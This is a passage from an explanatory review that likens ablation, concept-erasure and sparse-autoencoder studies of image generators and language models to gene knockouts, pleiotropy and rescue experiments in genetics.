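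Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Finding Dori*. They used two existing methods to remove the neurons or weights responsible for each image, then optimised the text embedding to see whether any input could still produce it.

| Condition | Images reproduced from the original prompt | Images reproduced from an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 98% | – |
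| Neurons removed (NeMo) | 20% | 99% |
| Weights removed (Wanda) | 0% | 72% |
| Images the model had not memorised | 0% | 0% |

The last row is an important control because an embedding could force the model to draw any picture if it were optimised for long enough. That takes more than 500 steps, and the researchers used only 50, so the memorised images were still in the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different embeddings for the same image produced different activations, and that the two methods chose different weights for that image.

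This is redundancy, because the model can produce the image in more than one way. It is poor evidence of compensation, because the original prompt no longer produced the image once the weights were removed, and the researchers had to search for an input that did.

### Do later denoising steps repair earlier damage?

If an experimenter removes a feature at one denoising step, a diffusion model could put back what is missing at the next, because the same network processes the picture again. A language model lacks this form of repair when it predicts a single word.

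The available evidence suggests that large errors usually persist. In examples from *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026), an early step drew an animal with an incoherent shape, and later steps added teeth, eyes and a tongue without correcting the shape. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (2025) reports that flawed regions stopped changing while the picture around them continued to develop, even with 1,000 steps. The paper's method repairs these regions by adding a little noise, which the remaining steps can absorb.

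Errors may even grow from one step to the next. Some methods speed up a generator by storing its numbers less precisely or by reusing activations from an earlier step, which introduces small errors. *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) calculates the factor by which one step can multiply an existing error and finds it is consistently above 1. This factor applies to the directions in which errors grow fastest, so errors in other directions could still shrink.

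These are errors in drawing or arithmetic, and a missing feature may behave differently. But one result on features is similar. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed FLUX's cat features during only the first two of four steps, the cat usually did not return in the last two, even though the features could then work normally.

### Retraining after a removal

If researchers retrain a generator after removing parts, its weights can adjust, as HVC did after the loss of Nif. *TinyFusion* (2024) tested this with DiT-XL/2, removing 14 of its 28 layers and then training the rest for 100,000 steps. The researchers compared several ways of choosing which layers to remove. They measured the network's error immediately after the removal and the quality of its pictures after retraining, the latter by FID (lower is better).

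| Rule for choosing the layers | Error right after removal | FID after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest error among 100,000 random choices | 0.20 | 20.69 |
| Layers that do least harm when removed | 0.21 | 21.15 |
| Choice learned by TinyFusion | 0.98 | 5.73 |
| Median error among the random choices | 0.99 | 6.45 |
| Keep the first and last layers and thin out the middle evenly | 1.28 | 7.43 |
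| Largest error among the random choices | 37.69 | Training failed |

The networks with the least immediate damage ended up much worse than those with moderate damage. But moderate damage didn't guarantee recovery, since another rule started with an error of 0.85 and ended with an FID of 25.92. Immediate damage is evidently a poor guide to how well a generator can learn to work without a part.

The experiment tested whole layers and overall quality, so it cannot show whether a generator relearns a particular concept in a different way. It is also like injuring an adult animal and letting it recover. The counterpart of a gene knockout would be to train a generator with some part permanently disabled from the start, and compare it with one that loses the same part after training.

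### An experiment on hats

The methods of Gong and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues could be applied directly to an image generator. SDXL Turbo would suit the purpose because it has a trained set of SAE features and can draw a picture in a single step, which rules out repair by later steps. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Generate many pictures of people in hats, remove the main hat features and measure how far the hat score falls.
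2. Measure the effect of removing every other feature, with the hat features present and with them removed, and pick those whose effect grows most. Repeat this after removing other features that change the picture equally.
3. Remove the hat features again while holding the suspected backups at their original values. Any further drop in the hat score measures how much they had been compensating.
4. Lower the hat features in small stages, from their usual level to their level in a matching picture without a hat, and see whether the suspected backups respond steadily or switch on suddenly.

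Many features will become more active only because hair now appears where the hat was. The third step separates these features from true backups, because holding a hair feature down should not weaken the remaining hat.

Repeating the experiment with four denoising steps would test for repair over time. The experimenter would remove the hat features at the first step only and let the remaining steps run normally. If the hat returned, the experimenter would then block the suspected backups at the later steps, one step at a time, to find out when the repair happens.

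## Erasing a concept from the weights and trying to restore it

A knockout mouse lacks the targeted gene from conception and can pass the loss on to its offspring, whereas most ablations of an image generator last for a single run. Concept erasure is the closest counterpart to a heritable knockout. It changes a generator's weights so that the model stops producing a chosen concept, such as one artist's style. The change affects every picture the model makes afterwards, and every copy of the model carries it.

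Component attribution erases a concept by setting a few weights to zero. Most other methods adjust the weights until the model generates something else when a prompt names the concept.

### How an erasing edit works

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method in which the user picks an anchor concept for the model to generate instead of the target. The anchor is usually broader than the target. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the anchor was "cat", and for Van Gogh it was paintings in general.

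To erase Grumpy Cat, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures from 200 prompts about cats, then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. During training, the network receives a noisy picture of an ordinary cat and predicts the noise twice, once with each prompt. Training holds the prediction for "cat" fixed and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference:

$$\big\|\,\epsilon(x_t, \text{cat prompt}) - \epsilon(x_t, \text{Grumpy Cat prompt})\,\big\|$$

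An additional term keeps the network denoising ordinary cats correctly. The whole edit takes about five minutes.

This training uses no pictures of Grumpy Cat. It teaches the network to respond to one phrase the way it responds to another, but doesn't directly push it to lose whatever it uses to draw that cat's face. Kumari and colleagues also tried training the network to do badly on pictures of the target itself, but this did more damage to similar concepts.

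Other methods calculate the edit directly. A cross-attention layer uses a matrix $W$ to turn text vectors into keys or values. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe a method that looks for a new matrix $W'$. It should treat the erased concept's vector $c_e$ as $W$ treats the replacement's vector $c_t$, without moving far from $W$:

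$$\min_{W'}\; \|W'c_e - Wc_t\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|^2$$

Because both terms are squares, a formula gives the answer without any training. For a single erased concept whose vector has length 1, the edit changes the output for any concept $d$ by

$$W'd - Wd = \frac{c_e \cdot d}{1+\lambda}\; W(c_t - c_e)$$

The dot product $c_e \cdot d$ is 1 for the erased concept and 0 for a concept whose vector is at right angles to the erased concept's vector. If $\lambda$ is small, the erased concept moves almost all the way to its replacement, and a concept with a dot product of 0.8 moves 80% as far in the same direction. An edit can therefore harm similar concepts because their text vectors are similar, even if the generator draws them with separate parts. The harm should be smaller when the replacement is close to the erased concept, because $c_t - c_e$ is then small.

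### Redirecting a concept or removing it

*SELECT* (2025) describes concept erasure in general as redirecting a target concept to an anchor concept. If an edit changes only how words influence the picture, the part of the model that turns an internal signal for "cat" into fur and whiskers can survive. This is roughly like disabling a gene's promoter, where copying starts, while leaving its protein-coding part intact. *VisualErase* (2026) makes the same point, that redirecting the text does not necessarily remove the model's ability to draw the target.

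Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call redirection "guidance-based avoidance" and contrast it with "destruction-based removal", in which the model loses the ability to generate the concept. The two are hard to tell apart with ordinary prompts. They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles, and with each method a classifier found the erased concept in fewer than 5% of pictures on average. The methods differed more in how well they preserved unrelated concepts, which the classifier still recognised in 70–75% of pictures after three methods that seemed to redirect and in 52–60% after three that seemed to come closer to removal.

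Some failures of erasure also look like redirection. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that after an edit erased a category such as "vehicle", members such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases. A model that had lost the ability to draw vehicles could not have drawn a car. Lu and colleagues and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), among others, have examined more generally whether concepts missing from ordinary pictures can return under other conditions, and these concepts often can.

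### Which other concepts suffer

If erasing churches also ruins monasteries, the same weights may draw both. Bui and colleagues looked for such connections among 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of each of the others, and counted how often a classifier had the right answer among its five best guesses. The damage that erasing concept $e$ does to concept $j$ is the drop in this score:

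$$\Delta(e, j) = G_{\text{before}}(j) - G_{\text{after}}(j)$$

Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, removed it completely and made other dogs harder to recognise, but hardly affected most other things. The other erasures followed the same pattern, except that pictures of oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold a church bell) became worse whatever the researchers erased, including Van Gogh and Taylor Swift.

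The original model already drew these two concepts poorly, scoring about 60–80% on them when most others were near 100%. Any disturbance probably makes many of their pictures unrecognisable to the classifier. Someone who measured only oboes would conclude that almost everything in the model helps to draw them. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the two fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors.

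Bui and colleagues also erased all 25 concepts at once and tested 75 others. The table shows the results for Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a widely used method that retrains some of the weights.

| Concepts tested | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 erased concepts | 96.7% | 21.7% |
| Similar: other dogs, foxes, wolves and hyenas | 100% | 94.4% |
| Similar: other vehicles | 100% | 79.4% |
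| Similar: other buildings | 97.4% | 77.0% |
| Similar: other instruments | 98.8% | 33.4% |
| Similar: other devices | 92.0% | 21.6% |
| Unrelated: mammals | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Unrelated: fruit | 100% | 81.6% |
| Unrelated: furniture | 96.8% | 64.6% |

On average, recognition fell by 36 percentage points for similar concepts and by 19 for the ten groups of unrelated ones. The damage was still greater for concepts similar to the erased ones, but after so many erasures it had spread through much of the model. Another method, UCE, erased all 25 concepts perfectly, but the classifier then recognised almost nothing else either, so this result doesn't show what any particular concept shares with another.

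Side effects also depend on what replaces the erased concept. Bui and colleagues found that redirecting the English springer to a close relative, the Clumber spaniel, damaged other concepts less than redirecting it to an empty prompt or something unrelated. A synonym did the least damage but barely erased the target. Both results fit the formula for calculated edits, in which the harm shrinks as the replacement gets closer to the original.

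The damage from one edit is therefore a poor measure of how much machinery two concepts share. If erasing one concept always erased the other, every successful edit would harm both. In a test that erased five classes of object and tried to keep five others, ESD preserved 56.1% of pictures of the kept classes. A method that chose a nearby replacement for each erased class preserved 95.6%, close to the unedited model's 97.6%. Both methods erased their targets in about 90% of pictures or more. Most of ESD's damage in this test was evidently avoidable, though the replacement method may have preserved the other classes by leaving the target's machinery in place.

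Erasing an object can also shift its attributes to another object, a side effect that has little to do with similarity. Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and then asked for a blue couch and a potted plant. The couch disappeared and the plant turned blue. Across the methods they tested, this kind of leakage became 17–26% more common after erasure. Probably "blue" still influences the picture but no longer has a couch to apply to. This resembles vertical pleiotropy, because the direct effect, the loss of the couch, leads to a second effect, the blue plant.

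### Pleiotropy or similar meaning?

A mouse without tyrosinase has white fur and unpigmented eyes, but both result from the missing pigment. Likewise, if an edit that erases dogs also erases puppies, the model has not lost two different things. Damage to concepts that differ from the erased one in appearance or meaning would be better evidence of pleiotropy.

Meaning and appearance are hard to separate, though. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports damage to concepts chosen because they look like the erased one. Its tests include erasing "cat" and asking for a cheetah, and erasing "seal" and asking for a manatee. But seals and manatees are both sea mammals, so the words may also be close in meaning.

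The table from Bui and colleagues offers a better comparison. Erasing wind instruments damaged images of organs, grand pianos, guitars, drums and cellos, even though a piano looks little like a trombone. By contrast, erasing five breeds of dog barely affected images of chihuahuas, mastiffs, foxes, wolves and hyenas, which share much of their anatomy with the erased dogs. If ESD had destroyed the parts of the model that draw a dog's body, images of these animals should have become much worse. Associations between words seem to explain more of the damage here than shared shapes do.

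Erasing one concept often harmed a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain the harm. Some of the asymmetry may arise because certain concepts, like the oboe, are easily damaged.

There is also evidence that concepts overlap inside the denoising network. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) recorded one layer's activations for many prompts and estimated what share of a concept's region overlaps with those of its neighbours. This share, which they call $\kappa$, was 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles. STEREO, an especially thorough erasure method, scored only 1.8 for preserving neighbouring concepts when it erased dogs, compared with 32.0 when it erased castles.

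Wang and colleagues prove that some of this damage is unavoidable, provided that pictures change smoothly with activations and that erasing a concept must move its activations by some minimum amount:

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, $\gamma$ limits how far the edit moves other concepts' activations on average, and $L$ is how sharply the pictures can change with the activations. Erasing a concept completely ($\varepsilon = 0$) must disturb other concepts whenever there is any overlap. None of the 13 methods tested combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighbours.

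Some of the overlap between related concepts probably arises in the denoising network. In SDXL, the text vectors of nine out of ten concepts overlapped with those of their neighbours. In FLUX, one of the text encoders showed no measurable overlap for any of the five concepts tested, yet erasing a concept still selectively damaged its neighbours. However, two concepts can have similar activations in one layer without the same weights producing both. The damage to neighbours shows that related concepts are hard to separate, but it is weak evidence that any one part of the model has several unrelated functions.

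### A rescue experiment

Shi and colleagues' experiment is looser than a genetic rescue because it does not change the edited weights. It only adds a signal from the original model while the edited model generates an image.

The researchers used matched prompts to isolate what the original model does for a cat, such as one prompt for a cat on a busy city sidewalk and another for a dog in the same place. Subtracting the feature activity for the dog from that for the cat leaves mostly what differs between the animals, because both prompts share the street. The researchers picked SAE features for which the edit had weakened this difference and added the original differences to the edited model. As a control, they randomly assigned the same values to an equal number of other features.

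They tested the signal on new scenes, counting only cases where the original model drew the concept and the edited one did not. The table shows how often a detector found the concept after it was erased with a version of ESD that changes only cross-attention.

| Erased concept | With the selected features | With random features |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 0% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 0% |
| Truck | 96% | 4% |
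| Fire hydrant | 69% | 0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 0% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat's style | 94% | 0% |
| Kirchner's style | 5% | 0% |

The researchers counted a rescue as successful if the selected features beat random ones by at least 20 percentage points. Across six erasure methods, the rescue succeeded in 21 of 23 testable combinations of object and method, but in only 5 of 19 combinations of style and method. All five were for Seurat's style, and Monet's did not return under any method.

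The figure for cats is uncertain because it represents 14 of 19 pictures and comes from the better of two ways of choosing where to add the signal. The other way gave 53%. Shi and colleagues had also looked at results from the test scenes before settling some details of the method, so they call all the results exploratory.

The researchers then held the procedure fixed and tested it on new scenes, using cats erased by UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the selected features and in none with random ones. It found a cat in only 21 of 48 pictures from the original model, because this time the researchers kept every picture. In a separate sample, human raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the selected features and 2 of 20 with random ones. The effect is real but smaller than the first results suggest. A trial on FLUX with English springers nearly failed, with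 11 of 48 for the selected features and 8 of 48 for random ones.

Some apparent rescues restored only part of the concept. Some pictures had cat fur but no cat, and in some of the bicycle pictures, repeated frames replaced the person in the prompt. The detector for Seurat, who painted in small dots, classified each picture using a list of artists and a few general labels. When the researchers added "a pointillist painting" to the list, the success rate fell from 94% to 19%, because the signal had mostly restored dots.

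### Restoring a concept or supplying it

Shi and colleagues caution that the added signal may supply the concept, since it carries information from the original model. In an early version of the experiment, they gave the edited model 40 prompts for a dog and added the cat signal. A cat appeared in 29 of the pictures, compared with 3 when they added random features. The signal can evidently produce a cat when the prompt doesn't ask for one, so it does more than repair the link between the word "cat" and the picture.

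But the signal is the same at every location and every denoising step, so it contains no layout. The edited network still has to provide the cat's body, pose and place on the sidewalk. It might do this with cat-specific parts that survived the edit. It might also use the parts that draw dogs and other animals, with the signal pushing the result away from a dog and towards a cat.

A successful rescue therefore shows that the selected features are sufficient to produce a cat in the edited model, and that later layers can still respond to them. As with causal tracing, it does not show that they are necessary in the original model.

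A failed rescue proves less, because the fault may lie in the features selected. The selected features did not restore Monet's style, but under one of the edits, adding the average difference across all the activations brought it back in 88% of pictures, so the edited model could still produce the style. The detector had recognised Monet in only 47% of the original model's pictures, so this broader signal probably made the style stronger than it had been originally, which looks more like supplying a style than restoring one.

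Failure to restore the concept would be more informative if the same features worked in the original model. If they turned an ordinary painting into a Monet there but did nothing in the edited model, the edit would have damaged something the features depend on. Without this check, the failure might only mean that the researcher picked the wrong features. Shi and colleagues found that features chosen for their association with a concept can destroy it when added to the original model.

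Researchers could test whether a successful signal supplies the concept by training a generator on pictures without cats, then training a copy of it further on pictures that include them. If features from the copy made the first generator draw cats, the signal would be enough to create a concept the network had never learned. If they did not, the return of cats after erasure would be much stronger evidence that the edit had left behind something specific to cats.

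## Whether a network has parts that correspond to genes

The tyrosinase gene occupies a known stretch of DNA that any laboratory can find and that existed before anyone planned the experiment, so a geneticist who disables it doesn't have to decide what counts as the gene. An experimenter who ablates a cat feature usually has to train an SAE first, and another SAE might have produced different features. The ablation still shows the effect of removing a particular direction from the activations, but if the generator has no such unit of its own, the question of what the feature is for may have no answer.

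### Three features in two dimensions

One reason to doubt that networks have such units is superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with most features inactive at any moment. At most $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another in $n$ dimensions, so if a layer has more features than neurons, some of their directions must overlap.

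Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, for a hat, glasses and a beard, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{hat} = (1,\,0) \qquad \text{glasses} = (-0.5,\,0.87) \qquad \text{beard} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The next layer measures each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so a picture with only glasses gives 0 for the hat, 1 for the glasses and 0 for the beard. The network can therefore tell three things apart with two neurons, as long as the three rarely occur together.

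An experimenter now removes the hat direction, which in this layer means setting the first neuron to zero.

| Picture contains | Hat, glasses, beard before | Hat, glasses, beard after |
|---|---|---|
| Hat | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Glasses | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Beard | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| Hat and glasses | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Glasses and beard | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

In pictures without a hat, glasses and beards each lose a quarter of their strength, and both disappear when they occur together. Someone who tested only bearded men in glasses would conclude that the direction produces beards and glasses, while someone who tested only people in hats and glasses would conclude that it suppresses glasses. These effects come entirely from the angles between the directions, although they look like pleiotropy.

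Ablation with an SAE is cleaner because it subtracts only the hat's own contribution, so it changes nothing in a picture without a hat. But in the picture with a hat and glasses, it raises the reading for glasses from 0.5 to 1, so even a perfect SAE could not remove the hat without side effects. The SAE also has to infer which features are present, and the activations don't always determine this. The three directions add up to zero, so a picture with a hat, glasses and a beard has the same activations as a picture with none of them. In such cases, an SAE favours explanations with few active features, but this preference is a property of the SAE and may not be a property of the network.

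Real layers have many more dimensions. In an SDXL Turbo block, which has 1,280, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, so removing one feature would barely disturb another. But these small overlaps add up. If 160 features with random directions were active at equal strength, together they would typically shift the reading of any one feature by about 35% of that strength. Related features, such as those for a hat and a cap, probably also overlap more than random ones do.

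### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds units that the network already has, training it again should find the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs as well as they could, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

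In one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear and accurate descriptions, so a feature that is easy to name will not necessarily appear in another SAE.

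The closest result on images comes from DINOv2, a network that converts pictures into vectors for other programs to use. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that the matched features of two SAEs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the features reappear in a rerun and the other half are new. This doesn't follow from the average alone, which would be the same if every feature had a mediocre match. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its best match in the other.

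As a remedy, Fel and colleagues proposed requiring every feature vector to be a weighted average of real activations. Features then agreed much better between runs. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that these runs had all started from the same feature vectors. They repeated the experiment on DINOv2's activations for pictures of rabbits and measured the distance between the features of two runs, where 0 means identical.

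| Type of SAE | Starting feature vectors | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 |
| With the weighted-average rule | Same in both runs | 0.243 |
| Ordinary | Same in both runs | 0.068 |

The two runs agreed because they shared a start, and the rule reduced their agreement. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the two runs different starts, in Pythia 160M, SAEs with the rule converged more slowly than ordinary ones. Agreement between two SAEs is evidence about the network only if they had different starts.

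DINOv2 does not generate pictures, and similar tests on diffusion models are hard to find. An experimenter could easily run one by training several SAEs on the same generator and repeating a hat ablation with each SAE's hat features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the chance that a similar one would appear in another SAE. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. That average is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the SAEs were smaller and the test was easier, because it compared only decoder vectors and let several features match the same one.

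Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Two SAEs may therefore describe one region with different axes, as two maps of a city can have grids at different angles. Ablating a single feature tests an arbitrary slice of such a region, so an experimenter would do better to ablate the whole region.

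### Hats, fedoras and blue squares

The features an SAE learns also depend on how many it can have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its units can be divided further. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. An added feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made the reconstruction worse duplicated information it already had.

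The smaller SAEs were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Other features were narrower versions of ones the smaller SAE had, which researchers call feature splitting. One SAE might have a single feature for hats, while a larger one has separate features for fedoras and bowlers. Removing the fedora feature would then leave bowlers unaffected, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network has a backup for drawing hats.

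Larger SAEs also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of circles, squares and triangles that can each be red, green or blue. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for every picture. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one per picture. SAE training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combined features.

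Removing "blue" with the small SAE changes circles, squares and triangles, so the feature seems to have broad effects, whereas removing "blue square" with the large SAE changes only blue squares, so that feature seems highly specific. Since the network is the same in both experiments, how pleiotropic its features appear depends partly on the SAE's size, which the researcher chose before training it.

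To check whether real features divide in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature vectors of a large SAE. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a sample of 1,000 features, a language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the feature vectors, so the parts don't fully account for the features.

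### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs can recover units that are known to exist. They built artificial activations from 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common. The best design found 43%, and it found 99.9% when every feature was equally common. SAEs may therefore miss features for things an image generator seldom draws, such as a bowler hat.

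The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues instead trained handicapped SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with ordinary ones. Some had to keep random encoder weights, and some had to keep their feature vectors at or near random starting values. If the usual tests detect real units, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these, but the scores were close. On an automated version of the test of how well people can describe features, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On causal editing, the test closest to the experiments on image generators, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

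The baseline that did so well is less random than it sounds, because the SAEs with nearly random vectors could move each vector as long as its cosine similarity to the starting value stayed above 0.8. Within that limit, a vector can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions in the same space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. SAEs whose vectors stayed completely random scored only 0.56 on causal editing. A similar check on CLIP's image encoder gave a less clear result. The results show that a successful edit is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own units, but they do not show that SAE features are random.

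Researchers can also run their methods on an untrained network, which has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this with a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people, and the standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance. SAEs, and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. An untrained generator draws no hats, so removing a hat from a finished picture is less prone to this error than naming a feature.

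### The case for neurons

Neurons exist independently of any SAE, so everyone who studies a given network finds the same ones, each with its own fixed set of weights. Researchers moved away from neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies from 2026 argue that the move was a mistake. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's workings can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its feed-forward layers as with SAE features.

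Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes the boldest version of the argument. It re-examines InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the best-known evidence for superposition. One of the network's neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, retrained the network, keeping its size and training data but adding later design improvements. People could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer.

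Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks stood for broader categories, such as all cars, and neurons in the large networks stood for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts, by contrast, that a small network will pack unrelated things into the same neurons. If small networks do use broader categories, a layer with two neurons might use one for hats and the other for anything on a face. It would not represent hats, glasses and beards as three overlapping directions.

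For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, so it has the same effect on the output even though its inputs suggest two unrelated functions. In the cases sampled, a neuron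 contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The yeast gene *GCS1* is similarly puzzling because it appears to have several functions, which may all result from its role in secretion. In both cases, a researcher who counts only what the part does directly finds fewer functions.

One neuron is rarely enough to determine an answer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, even though most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact. In Yavuz's experiments, separate groups of neurons could each change the same answer, so there may be no single right group to remove.

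Researchers also disagree about how many neurons matter at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

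inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. It does mean that a complete explanation of even one output could involve hundreds of thousands of jobs.

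These results come from an image classifier and language models, and they may not carry over to image generators. Older evidence from generators is mixed. In the GANs that Bau and colleagues studied, some single units matched tables quite well. But in SDXL Turbo, swapping SAE features usually worked better than swapping neurons. If neurons were the generator's natural units, we would expect swapping them to work better than it did.

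### Genes are not tidy units either

Many genes are not separate parts with one function, as the comparison has so far assumed. Genes can overlap, as *YDL023C* and *GPD1* do in yeast, so that one deletion damages both. The DNA that controls a gene can also be far from it. The switch that turns on the gene *Shh* in a mouse's developing limbs is nearly a million DNA letters away from *Shh*, inside another gene. Mice without that switch have severely shortened limbs, although their *Shh* gene is intact.

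One gene can also make several products. Before a cell builds a protein, it cuts sections out of the gene's RNA copy and joins the rest, and it can do this in more than one way. The thyroid uses the human gene *CALCA* to make calcitonin, a hormone that affects calcium levels, while nerve cells use it to make a different molecule that widens blood vessels. Deleting the gene removes both. A geneticist who wants to know what calcitonin does has to remove it and leave the other product, just as an experimenter might need to remove only part of a feature if an SAE has combined several things in it.

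What a gene does also depends on where and when it is active. The proteins of *Hoxa3* and *Hoxd3* are interchangeable in mice, yet the two genes have different roles. Likewise, a feature can be just as good a unit if its effect changes with the prompt or the denoising step.

Many traits can't be traced to a single gene. *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) proposes the omnigenic model, in which genes influence one another so extensively that nearly every gene active in the relevant cells has some effect on a complex trait such as height. Under this model, a limited set of core genes affects the trait directly, but most of the inherited variation comes from the small, indirect effects of thousands of others. Removing one of these other genes would usually change height too little to notice.

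Coat colour in a white mouse is an unusually easy case, because a single enzyme is essential for the pigment. A painter's style may be more like height, to which many genes each contribute a little. If thousands of features each contribute a little to a Van Gogh, then style is the wrong trait to test by removing a single feature, and failing to find one responsible feature would not show that the generator lacks units.

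Even with these qualifications, a gene differs from a part of a network in that it has a physical place on a chromosome and an animal inherits it as a unit. Gregor Mendel inferred such units in the 1860s from the proportions of traits in crossbred peas, long before anyone could read DNA. Breeding and sequencing are independent methods that lead to the same gene. The gene's exact limits may be debatable, but its existence doesn't depend on either method.

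An SAE feature has no comparable boundary. Its vector usually spreads over all 1,280 numbers at a location in an SDXL Turbo block, and the vector is stored in the SAE, not in the generator. Features can persist across related models. Surkov and colleagues found that features from SDXL Turbo also worked in SDXL. But related models share their weights as a whole, and no process like crossbreeding separates one feature from the others to show that it can be passed on alone.

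A neuron comes closer to having a boundary, because its incoming and outgoing weights are the same whatever tools the researcher uses. But it is not inherited separately either, and a generator trained from scratch may have no matching neuron.

### Building the units in

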